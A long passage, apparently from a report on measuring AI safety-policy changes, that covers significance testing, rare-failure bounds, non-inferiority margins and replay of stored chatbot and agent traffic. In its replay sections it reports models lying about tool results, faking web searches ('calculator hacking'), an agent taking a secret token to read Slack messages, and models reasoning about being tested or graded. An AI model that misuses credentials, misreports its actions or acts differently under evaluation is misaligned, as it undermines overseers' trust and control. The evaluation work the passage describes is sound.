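The current policy catches 900 and the candidate 880, as before. McNemar's test ignores the 920 cases on which the policies agree and asks whether the other 80 split evenly. If the policies were equally good at catching harm, each of the 80 would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a coin toss. With b cases that only the current policy catches and c that only the candidate catches, the statistic is

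(b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5.0

Two equally good policies would produce a value this large about 2.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.025), so the rise in missed harm is significant at the 5% level. If the same 100 and 120 misses had come from two separate groups of a million requests, p would be about 0.18.

Pairing helps because the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, and the covariance is positive when two systems tend to do badly on the same cases (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). In the example, pairing reduces the variance of the difference in misses from 220 to 80. To reach 80% power, the company would need about 1.6 million requests if it ran each one through both policies, or 8.6 million if it split them between two arms. The example's significant result was somewhat lucky, since a million paired requests would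 produce one only about 61% of the time.

The test uses only the harmful cases, so a set of 1,000 labelled harmful requests can give the same statistic as a million requests of ordinary traffic, though it has the usual weakness of a fixed test set.

When there are few disagreements, an exact version of the test uses the coin-toss probabilities directly. If there are six harmful cases that only the candidate misses and none that only the candidate catches, p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) uses an exact test of this kind to decide whether to release new versions of a small language model that trains on tasks it proposes itself.

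If a candidate only loosens the current policy, then whenever the two disagree about a harmful case, the candidate allows it and the current policy blocks it. Missed harm therefore can't fall, and the company needs an estimate of the increase more than a significance test. Pairing doesn't help with outcomes that depend on users' reactions, because each user sees only one policy's answer.

### When nobody has seen a failure

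A company will usually find no instances of the most serious harms. If failures have a true rate p, the probability of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rule of three therefore puts the upper 95% limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n cases without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication of a procedure.

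If reviewers read 4,000 randomly chosen allowed requests and find no missed harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.075%, or 750 missed harms per million requests. That is seven and a half times the number in the example. To support a claim that a failure is rarer than one in a million, the company needs 3 million cases with no failures. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for side effects of drugs. If 300 of the 4,000 requests were in Hindi, the limit for Hindi would be 1%. The limit is the highest rate the data can't rule out, and the real rate may be far lower.

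Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The probability that it appears at least once in a sample of one million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs on average once in 10 million conversations, a company would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At one billion conversations a day, this failure would happen about 100 times.

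A single appearance may also go unnoticed among hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations. Before looking at GPT-5.4's production data, Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for them to expect to find it. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only after 10 occurrences, and allowed for up to 10 new kinds with at most a 5% chance of missing any. With about 700,000 sampled items, the lowest detectable rate was one in 35,000 (0.00286%). For known behaviours, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the same method a limit of about one in 200,000 messages.

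Some researchers try to forecast rare failures before they occur. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a dangerous answer, even if no such answer had appeared yet, then extrapolated from the riskiest prompts in a small set to a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are too coarse to distinguish policies that differ by 20%, but they could warn of a failure that a small test would miss.

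*PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing examples of a rare behaviour on demand, such as training a model on the few responses that show it. It checks the methods using 50 million responses sampled from a small model for each of 20 prompts. The examples these methods produce show what a failure would look like, but not how often it would happen.

### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

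A test with 7,800 requests per arm would almost never find a significant rise in missed harm, even if the candidate doubled it. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) warned medical researchers against treating such results as evidence of no difference. If a company promotes every candidate that shows no significant rise, it can make promotion easier by collecting less data.

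A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before the comparison, the company sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening it would accept. It promotes the candidate only if the data rule out anything worse.

In the paired example, the candidate misses 20 more harmful cases per million, with a standard error of √80, or about 9. The one-sided 95% limits lie 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, at about 5 and 35. Three different rules then give different decisions:

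| Margin (extra missed harms per million) | Promote unless the lower limit exceeds the margin ("no detected harm") | Promote if the estimate is within the margin | Promote if the upper limit is within the margin (non-inferiority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Promote | Keep current | Keep current |
| 30 | Promote | Promote | Keep current |
| 50 | Promote | Promote | Promote |

With a margin of 50, the candidate passes the non-inferiority test even though it catches significantly fewer harmful cases by McNemar's test. The two results are compatible because the candidate is worse, but by less than the company had decided to accept.

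Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated these rules for a model update with 32 slices, or subgroups of the data, and 512 examples in each. On one slice, the update was slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. The no-detected-harm rule released it in 99.7% of trials, the rule based on the estimate in 41% and the non-inferiority test in 2.6%. With one slice, the no-detected-harm rule released the update in 92.7% of trials. The rate was higher with 32 slices because a standard correction for multiple tests required stronger evidence of harm on each slice.

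This protection also means that good candidates often fail. In an experiment with real images of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues' procedure kept the old model in every run because there was too little data to certify a new one. A non-inferiority test needs more data the closer the true worsening is to the margin. With a margin of 30 and a true rise of 20, the paired comparison would need about 5 million requests for 80% power. If the true rise were zero and the policies disagreed just as often, about 550,000 would be enough.

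When *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) finds no change in a model's behaviour, it reports the largest change the test could have missed. It also compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. A company can do the same by testing its current policy against itself. A classifier with a fixed threshold should make the same decision each time it sees the same input, but a model that decides for itself when to refuse may not. The amount of disagreement shows how much of a measured difference between policies could be noise.

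If a model does the grading, the test also has to allow for the grader's errors. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives a pass mark that does so.

Small increases allowed by the margin can also add up. Ten successive candidates that each add 20 missed harms per million would raise the total from 100 to 300 per million, though each might pass against its predecessor. The company can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier policy. *The Frontier Must Grow* has a similar rule that accuracy can't drop by more than five percentage points on the test set of any earlier release. But that rule applies only to the measured drop, so a larger true drop could pass if the test set is small.

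### Looking before the end

A 5% significance level limits the chance of a false finding to 5% only if the company checks the result once. If it checks ten times at even intervals and stops at the first significant difference, that chance rises to about 19%. Stopping early is also risky for safety policy changes because a fall in wrongful blocks may be clear after thousands of requests, while a rise in missed harm may take millions to detect. A team that stops as soon as the fall is significant will not have enough data to detect the rise.

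One remedy is a group sequential design, in which the company plans in advance when to look at the results and requires stronger evidence at each look. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends planned looks for clinical trials, but that fixing them in advance is rarely practical for online tests. The alternative is an always-valid test. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) defines p-values that control the rate of false findings no matter when the company stops the test.

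A simple always-valid test for missed harm works like a series of bets:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. When a harmful case turns up that only the candidate misses, multiply the score by 1.25.
3. When one turns up that only the current policy misses, multiply it by 0.75.
4. Conclude that the candidate is worse if the score ever reaches 20.

If both kinds of case are equally likely, the score stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check the score after every case. In the paired example, the score after the full million requests would be 1.25⁵⁰ × 0.75³⁰, or about 12.5. That is below 20, although McNemar's test on the same data gave a significant result. At the same pace, the score would pass 20 after about 1.2 million requests, so being able to stop at any time requires more data. The multipliers 1.25 and 0.75 work best if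 the candidate accounts for five-eighths of these misses. Since nobody knows the true split in advance, practical methods average over many possible pairs of multipliers.

It makes sense for a company to monitor continuously for harm and withdraw the candidate at any time, but to promote it only after collecting the planned amount of data. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) takes this approach in simulations of Spotify's decision rule. Its tests for deterioration allow ten looks at the data, while its tests for success and non-inferiority allow one.

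### Many measures, and many requests from one user

A real comparison tracks more than two rates. It may cover missed harm in biology, cybersecurity and self-harm, each in several languages, along with wrongful blocks and response times. Spotify's rule ships a change only if all of these are true:

- At least one success metric is significantly better.
- Every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior, meaning that the data rule out a decline larger than its margin.
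- No metric is significantly worse.
- No check on the experiment itself fails, such as whether the two groups have the expected sizes.

Success metrics need a correction for multiple tests because, with 20 of them and no real effect, at least one will probably look significant by chance. Schultzberg and colleagues divide the 5% significance level by the number of success metrics. *evalci* offers two other standard corrections, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg, and applies them to every comparison the user runs.

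Guardrails don't need that correction, because a harmful change has to pass all of them. But this requirement also makes harmless changes more likely to fail. With ten independent guardrails at 80% power each, a harmless change passes all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). For one success metric and ten guardrails, Schultzberg and colleagues' basic correction requires about 98% power for each to restore 80% power for the whole decision. Each guardrail then needs a little more than twice as much data.

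Averaging everything into one score would avoid the problem but could hide the damage. Kaplan trained two models on harmful medical advice and found that they became more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. A single score across all his questions would not have shown the change. A company therefore has to choose a few categories important enough to have their own margins.

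The formulas so far also treat each request as independent. Requests from one user tend to resemble one another, so 20 requests from one person contain less information than one request from each of 20 people. If each user sends m requests and the correlation between them is ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the 7,800 requests per arm grow by a factor of 2.9 to about 22,700, even if no user affects another. Miller found a larger effect in DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large, so the same precision would take about nine times the data.

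Clustering especially distorts counts of missed harm, because one attacker may send dozens of versions of the same request. Suppose 20 of the 50 harmful cases that only the current policy caught came from one person. If the company counts that person once, the 50 to 30 split becomes 31 to 30, and the evidence against the candidate disappears. The candidate did let those 20 requests through, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle other people's requests. *The Frontier Must Grow* similarly counts each family of related test items once.

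### A limit on missed harm

The company also needs a rule that turns these measurements into a decision. One approach fixes a margin for missed harm and then minimises wrongful blocks:

1. Before the comparison, write down the margin for each category of harm, the sample size and the planned looks.
2. Run the current policy and every candidate on the same cases.
3. Reject any candidate whose upper limit on extra missed harm exceeds a margin.
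4. Among the rest, promote the one with the fewest wrongful blocks.
5. If none passes, keep the current policy, and test any repaired candidate on new data.

Step 3 needs care when there are many candidates, as when a company tries 100 thresholds for one classifier. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful, testing each at the 5% level released one of them in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Because thresholds have a natural order, the company can instead test them from strictest to loosest, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. This keeps the overall risk at 5%, provided the company fixes the order beforehand.

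GitHub set a rule of this kind for its leak scanner by limiting how much recall it could lose. The scanner used a language model to check possible leaks and suppress those it classified as harmless. GitHub protected recall because hiding a real leak can do more damage than asking a developer to review one more alert. It set separate limits for latency, cost and reliability. The team changed one major component at a time and compared each run with a known baseline. It treated the 95% fall in false alarms on offline data as enough reason to start an online experiment, but not as proof of how the scanner would behave in production.

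GitHub's earlier post, *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, describes a test without the constraint and reports a 75.76% reduction in false alarms against a target of 65%. The test used 1,500 alerts that customers had confirmed as false, so a scanner that suppressed every alert would have achieved a 100% reduction. The post mentions "strong detection performance" but gives no figure for recall.

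A constraint on unsafe behaviour also needs enough harmful test cases to detect a violation. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes an automated system that proposes new clauses for a safety prompt and accepts or rejects each after a test. The system accepted one clause that cut refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7% while unsafe behaviour stayed at 1.1%. It rejected two others that raised unsafe behaviour to 2.2% and 3.3%. Steps of 1.1 points suggest that the test had about 90 items and that one or two answers decided each rejection. One unsafe answer in 90 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, so the unchanged 1.1% is weak evidence that the accepted clause did not increase unsafe behaviour. The developers also changed the acceptance rule during the project, to compare only items that both versions had completed. The new rule was better, and they recorded the decisions under both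 rules, but choosing a rule after seeing results weakens any guarantee it gives.

The main argument for a limit is that people can agree on it without agreeing on how many refused students equal one dangerous answer. Outsiders can also check whether a company kept to it, and it caps the rise in harm however far wrongful blocks fall. But the cutoff is abrupt. With a margin of 30, 29 extra missed harms don't count against a candidate at all, while 31 disqualify it, no matter how many wrongful blocks it removes.

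### A price for both errors

The other approach uses weights like those in the earlier total-cost formula. If one missed harm has a price of c wrongful blocks, the company promotes the candidate when this expected loss is negative:

expected loss = c × expected extra missed harms − expected reduction in wrongful blocks

Suppose the company can choose among three thresholds, the middle one being the candidate from the million-request example:

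| Threshold | Extra missed harms per million | Fewer wrongful blocks per million |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 900 |
| Middle | 20 | 1,998 |
| Loose | 60 | 2,600 |

If one missed harm counts as much as 10 wrongful blocks, the loose threshold has the lowest expected loss. At a weight of 50 the middle threshold does, and at 100 the cautious one does. A margin of 30 would also select the middle threshold, if there were enough data to certify it. A company that chooses the middle threshold is acting as if one missed harm were worth between 15 and 73 wrongful blocks, even if it has never discussed a weight. Stating the weight would at least make it possible to check whether the company uses a similar one for its next change.

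Deciding how many blocked legitimate requests are as bad as one missed harm also makes it possible to use evidence too thin to pass a non-inferiority test. The current policy blocks 1,998 legitimate requests per million that the candidate would allow. In the paired example, the candidate plausibly misses 5 to 35 more harms per million. If one missed harm is as bad as fewer than about 57 blocked requests, the candidate is worth promoting anywhere in that range. If it is as bad as more than about 400, the candidate isn't worth promoting anywhere in the range. More data could change the decision only for values in between, so a company can work out whether a longer test is worth running.

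Schultzberg and colleagues prefer separate tests for practical reasons. Combining several outcomes into one number generally takes a lot of research and strong agreement within the company, and teams can find the result hard to interpret. They also think many teams would need expert help to use decision theory.

Weighing failures against wrongful blocks has a more basic problem when the harms are grave. Suppose a serious step towards a weapon counts as much as 10,000 wrongful blocks, and reviewers find none among a million requests that the candidate allows. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million. That would be a loss equal to 30,000 wrongful blocks, far more than the 1,998 the candidate removes, so the decision depends on what the company assumes about failures it has never seen. Too little data is also a problem for a margin, because ruling out a rate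 above one per million would take 3 million requests with no such failure. Experts who attack both policies directly can find these failures much sooner than sampling ordinary traffic can, but their success rate doesn't show how often real users would succeed.

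## Replaying stored traffic through the new policy

A replay gives the company a paired comparison of the two policies on its real mix of traffic, without changing the answers users receive. The company can also test any number of candidate policies on the same conversations.

Replay is limited because every stored conversation took place under the current policy. If the candidate policy would have led to a different response at some point, the user would probably have written something else next, and the rest of the stored conversation no longer applies.

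### Three kinds of replay

How much of the record stays useful depends on what the company runs again:

| Kind of replay | What the company does | What stays valid | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | Runs a new classifier or threshold on the stored text | Decisions up to and including the first one on which the policies differ | Everything after that decision |
| Regenerating | Has a new model, or the same model with a new system prompt, write the next reply | That one reply | The user's next message, which responded to the old reply |
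| Simulating an agent session | Has the new version carry out a whole task with imitation tools | The agent's actions, as far as the imitation tools behave like real ones | Effects on real systems and people |

Rescoring needs the fewest resources of these, but its results are easy to miscount. Suppose a nurse asks about the lethal dose of a painkiller, gets blocked, explains her job and then gets an answer. If the candidate policy would have answered her first question, she would have had no reason to send the second message, so the candidate's decision on that message shouldn't count. If a stricter candidate flags messages 4, 5 and 6 of a stored conversation, the replay shows three blocks, but the real user would have seen the first and might then have left or changed the subject. Counting each conversation only through the first message on which the two policies disagree avoids both errors.

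Rescoring also works better for a stricter candidate than for a looser one. When the candidate blocks a request the current policy allowed, reviewers can read the model's answer in the log to see what the block would have prevented. But the log may have no answer to a request the current policy blocked, or only one from a fallback model, which makes it harder to judge a candidate that would allow the request. In the million-request example, reviewers could recognise most of the 1,998 legitimate requests from their wording. The company would have to generate the missing answers to the 20 harmful ones, because the main model might have declined some of them itself.

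### Reweighting what the log contains

Williams and colleagues base their replay on an idea from a 2013 paper on online advertising by Léon Bottou and colleagues. The idea is to treat a change to a working system as an intervention and estimate what would have happened if the company had made the change earlier. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation, which means using data from one policy to estimate the results of another.

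If the old policy made some of its decisions at random, the company can weight each case in the log by how much more often the candidate would have made the same decision:

estimate = average of [P_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / P_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

Here xᵢ is a request, aᵢ is what the old policy did with it, and rᵢ is the outcome, such as 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Each P is the probability that a policy takes that action on that request. Suppose the old policy allows a random 20% of 1,000 borderline requests, and 10 of the 200 answers are harmful. If the new policy would allow 60%, each allowed case gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the company should expect it to produce 30 harmful answers from 1,000 such requests.

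Most safety policies have no such randomness. A classifier with a fixed threshold blocks every request that scores above it, so P_old is zero for the requests that a looser candidate would newly allow. The log contains no allowed examples of these requests to weight, so the formula omits any harm they would cause. A company can fill this gap only by letting through some requests it would otherwise block.

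The weights also become unreliable for long answers. If a new system prompt made each of the 200 words in a stored answer 10% less likely, the answer's weight would be 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one billionth. A few stored answers would dominate the estimate, and almost all the others would barely affect it.

A company can run the candidate policy on logged conversations instead of inferring its behaviour from old answers. This replay produces the candidate's own decision or reply, but the company still can't observe how the user would have responded to it.

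### OpenAI's test of regenerated replies

The study by Williams and colleagues, cited earlier for its comparison with test prompts, regenerated replies in stored conversations to forecast how new models would behave. It had five steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
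4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each, and record its rate in the replay as the forecast.
5. After the release, grade real traffic with the same instructions and compare the rates with the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and the rest from three earlier models in the series. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool had returned.

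The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the replay and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before any of them looked at the outcomes.

The earlier figures for predicting the direction of large changes, 92% for the replay and 54% for the difficult test prompts, come from only 13 cases. All 13 are about disallowed content, and only four come from the blind forecast. The replay was right in 12 cases and the prompts in 7. The prompts missed three cases because they drew no extremist content from any model, and so predicted no change. The replay was right in every case the prompts got right, plus five they got wrong. The exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is encouraging but not conclusive. Among all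 27 cases, including small changes, the replay was right in 20 and the prompts in 16.

The replay also forecast the rates themselves. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI, which means forecasting about 15 or 7 cases per 100,000 when the true rate is 10. Some misbehaviours are consistently a hundred times as common as others, so even a crude forecast would correlate well with outcomes. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for reusing the rates of GPT-5.2, the previous model.

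In the formal test, the replay did no better overall than assuming no change (p = 0.66), though it scored better in 11 of the 20 categories. Its biggest success was in predicting lies about tools, where it forecast 198 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate rose from 65 to 207. Its biggest failure was in predicting fabricated facts, where it forecast 127 and the actual rate rose from 268 to 322, so the old rate would have been a better guess.

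The replay forecast was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. This supports using replay to detect large changes, but a company can't know beforehand which rates will change. It should therefore report the no-change forecast next to the replay forecast and be cautious about small differences.

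The formal comparison with test prompts favoured the replay (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected an error that had made the test-prompt forecasts worse. They also corrected a copying mistake in the previous rate of fabricated facts, which had made the no-change assumption look worse. With the forecasts made before the release, the replay had no significant advantage over either alternative.

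### Where the errors came from

The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

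Calculator hacking was also the only new behaviour the method found. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automatic search in step 3 would have caught it before that model's release. So the replay could detect the behaviour and still give a badly wrong estimate of how common it would be in a later model.

To find the causes of such errors, the team compared three rates for GPT-5.4:

- its rate when it regenerated replies in GPT-5.2's conversations, which was the forecast
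- its rate when it regenerated replies in its own conversations
- its real rate in production

A gap between the last two has to come from the replay environment, because the model and the conversations are the same. A gap between the first two comes from the traffic, because only the conversations differ. These errors can partly cancel, but the environment caused most of the largest ones. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the production system, and has since fixed it.

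Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic is the same check as testing a current policy against itself. Any company can run this check before trusting a replay. If the current policy doesn't reproduce its known results, something is wrong with the setup.

A company can also remove much of the environment error by replaying both policies and comparing the two replays, instead of comparing a replay with production. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) takes this approach for the flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, both replied to the same GPT-5.5 conversations. OpenAI forecast that Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 on average. Sexual content rose by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health fell by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories,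 so chance alone could make up to one category in ten appear to change.

The environment had improved by then. When GPT-5.5 regenerated replies in its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2, much of which was probably noise. But later changes to the replay software made it impossible to fairly check the replay estimates OpenAI had published before GPT-5.5's release against production. To learn how good its forecasts are, a company has to keep the old measurement procedure working until it has the production results.

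Traffic also changes while a policy is in force. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation came from changes made during the deployment, such as updates to the system prompt. They had sampled conversations from long periods, but concluded that using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

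### Imitation tools for agents

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, such as running a program, editing a file or querying a website. In a replay, the new version may make calls that the old one never made, so the log has no results for them. Recreating every file and service as it stood at the time is often impossible, and letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

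Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tool results. They gave this simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same call and reproduce failures such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

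The test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To measure realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 read the same conversation with two endings, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. Without any of the four aids, it mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it also misbehaved at rates close to those in the real sessions.

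OpenAI later used the method on 54,218 internal coding tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's sessions for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged session, Astra was supposed to investigate duplicate notifications, but it extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance, since McNemar's test would give p ≈ 0.0002 even if no task was flagged for both. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, even though it had fewer flags overall.

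The simulation was less convincing this time. The judge, now Sol, mistook the simulated session for the real one in 42.6% of cases. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of its sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. If Astra behaved better because it suspected a test, the comparison would make it look safer than it is. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This partly addresses the concern, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

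Replays of ordinary chat have less of this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of regenerated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones, and in many of the real conversations it misclassified, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Williams and colleagues also looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how the model's work will be graded or monitored. It occurred in 62–76% of samples from tests designed to catch misbehaviour and 0.12% of production traffic. The rate in regenerated chat was close to the production rate.

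Replay could be easier in one respect for agents, because when a candidate policy blocks a step mid-session, the agent responds to the block before any person does, and the company can rerun the agent to see what it does next. But the session then diverges from the stored one, which makes the original tool results less useful to the simulator. OpenAI's comparisons changed the model but not the safeguards around it, so they don't show how realistic a simulation would remain after a block.

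### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers have no access to a company's stored traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Its creators collected these conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published.

Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but not accurate enough to decide a close case. On the dishonesty categories, the average error was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the model's private reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, as would be usual for an outsider. The difference was not statistically significant.

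WildChat could be a worse substitute for other companies' traffic, since all its users were talking to OpenAI's models. It is also getting old, because people now send files, connect tools and delegate long tasks. Auditors can use it to find large differences between two policies, but Cunningham and colleagues' refusal rates showed that it can't reliably establish how often either policy would block real users.

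### From new models to new rules

None of the 20 categories in the OpenAI study was wrongful refusal. The accuracy figures therefore cover bad behaviour that gets through, and don't show how well a replay would predict the number of legitimate users a new policy blocks. The figures also come from model changes, so how far they apply to a safety policy depends on which part of the policy changes.

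A new system prompt is the closest case, because the main model writes a new reply and the company can follow the same five steps. A new fallback model is similar, but only flagged requests need new replies.

Replaying stored traffic through a new classifier should remove much of the environment error, since a classifier gives the same score to the same text. This requires the log to contain all the text the classifier checks. Fable 5's classifiers check files and web search results as well as the user's message, so replaying only the messages would produce different decisions. For a new written rule, the company also has to relabel the stored cases.

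The replay should include every layer of the policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes an early use of the method that covered only one layer. Before the release, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 regenerate the last reply in conversations from GPT-5.2 and estimated that 99.9534% of its replies would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because the estimate left out the other safeguards, but Williams and colleagues later measured about 63 per 100,000 in production. Unless the grading had changed, the replay underestimated the rate, even though leaving out those safeguards should have made the estimate too high.

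OpenAI used the estimates mainly to look for large deteriorations. It would have investigated further if it had seen one in an important category. It didn't, so it took the results as one more sign that the release was unlikely to increase violations greatly. This is a reasonable use of a method with a typical error of 1.5, but a company that wants to know whether missed harm will rise by a fifth needs a more accurate method.

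Leaving layers out of the replay can also make a looser classifier look more helpful than it would be in production, since the main model may still refuse some of the newly allowed requests. The company has to send those requests through the model and the output classifier as well.

Online forums use a simpler form of replay. Reddit's Rules Hub uses a language model to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule, then reports, hides or removes the post, depending on what the moderators have chosen. Moderators can test a rule on older posts before switching it on, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). Moderators from more than 700 communities had tried the tool by August 2026.

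Rescoring suits this task because each post is complete before the rule applies to it, and its text is the same whichever rule is in force. Moderators can read the posts a rule would catch and judge whether it should catch them. To find what the rule misses, they also need to read some of the posts it wouldn't catch. But the preview depends on having enough past posts, and Reddit first released Rules Hub to new communities, which have few. Reddit doesn't yet consider the tool ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

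### Conversations missing from the log

Chatbot companies can't use all their traffic this freely. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's employees, the coding tool Codex and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models.

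Because of these gaps, a replay on the remaining traffic could underestimate both wrongful blocks and missed misuse. A pharmaceutical researcher who keeps triggering a biology classifier may well have an Enterprise account, and files alone cause some wrongful blocks. Someone who plans to misuse a model has reason to choose a temporary chat or opt out of data use, and attackers who automate their attempts would probably use the API. At a minimum, the company should compare flag rates between the included and excluded traffic, if its privacy rules allow it.

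The current policy also shapes who appears in the log. If biologists gave up on a chatbot because it refused their questions, a replay of last month's traffic would show few people benefiting from a looser classifier. Some of those biologists might return after the change, and so might people with worse intentions. A new model or tool can likewise attract uses that are missing from the log. Replaying more old traffic doesn't fill these gaps, and the larger sample can make a wrong answer look more certain.

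A replay also can't show how users would react to the new policy. Someone whose request is newly blocked may rephrase it until it gets through, but the replay would record only the successful block. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns of a conversation didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, but they were comparing models, and a safety policy gives people a particular reason to change what they write. OpenAI tests its models against simulated users who adapt to each reply in conversations about self-harm and mental health. These users are deliberately difficult, so the results show how a model can fail but not how often it will.

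To find failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample, Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more of the risky conversations and reweighting the results, as in the sampling method for missed harm. This would help with rare failures that existing conversations can provoke, but not with failures that require a tool or an ability users didn't have when they wrote those conversations.

### Privacy and retention

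A replay reuses conversations that people wrote for another purpose. Before its analysis, OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying information from the conversations, and it published only totals. These steps reduce the privacy risk but do not eliminate it, because a detailed description of an illness or a dispute at work can identify a person who never gives their name.

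Removing identifiers also limits what a company can replay, because some safeguards depend on information about the user as well as the conversation. For example, OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18, and it trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk. If the stored conversation has lost the age estimate or the flag, the replay will apply the wrong rules. A company could keep a broad label such as "under 18" and discard the account number, although every label it keeps makes the conversation a little easier to trace.

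Reviewing disagreements creates another privacy problem. The cases on which two safety policies differ are likely to involve drugs, sex, illness or suicide, which are the conversations people would least want a stranger to read. Williams and colleagues used model graders, so people did not have to read every case. A company that does the same will need fewer human readers, but its results will be subject to the grader errors described earlier. It could use a model to sort the disagreements, have trained staff read a small random sample from each group, and delete the text after recording the label.

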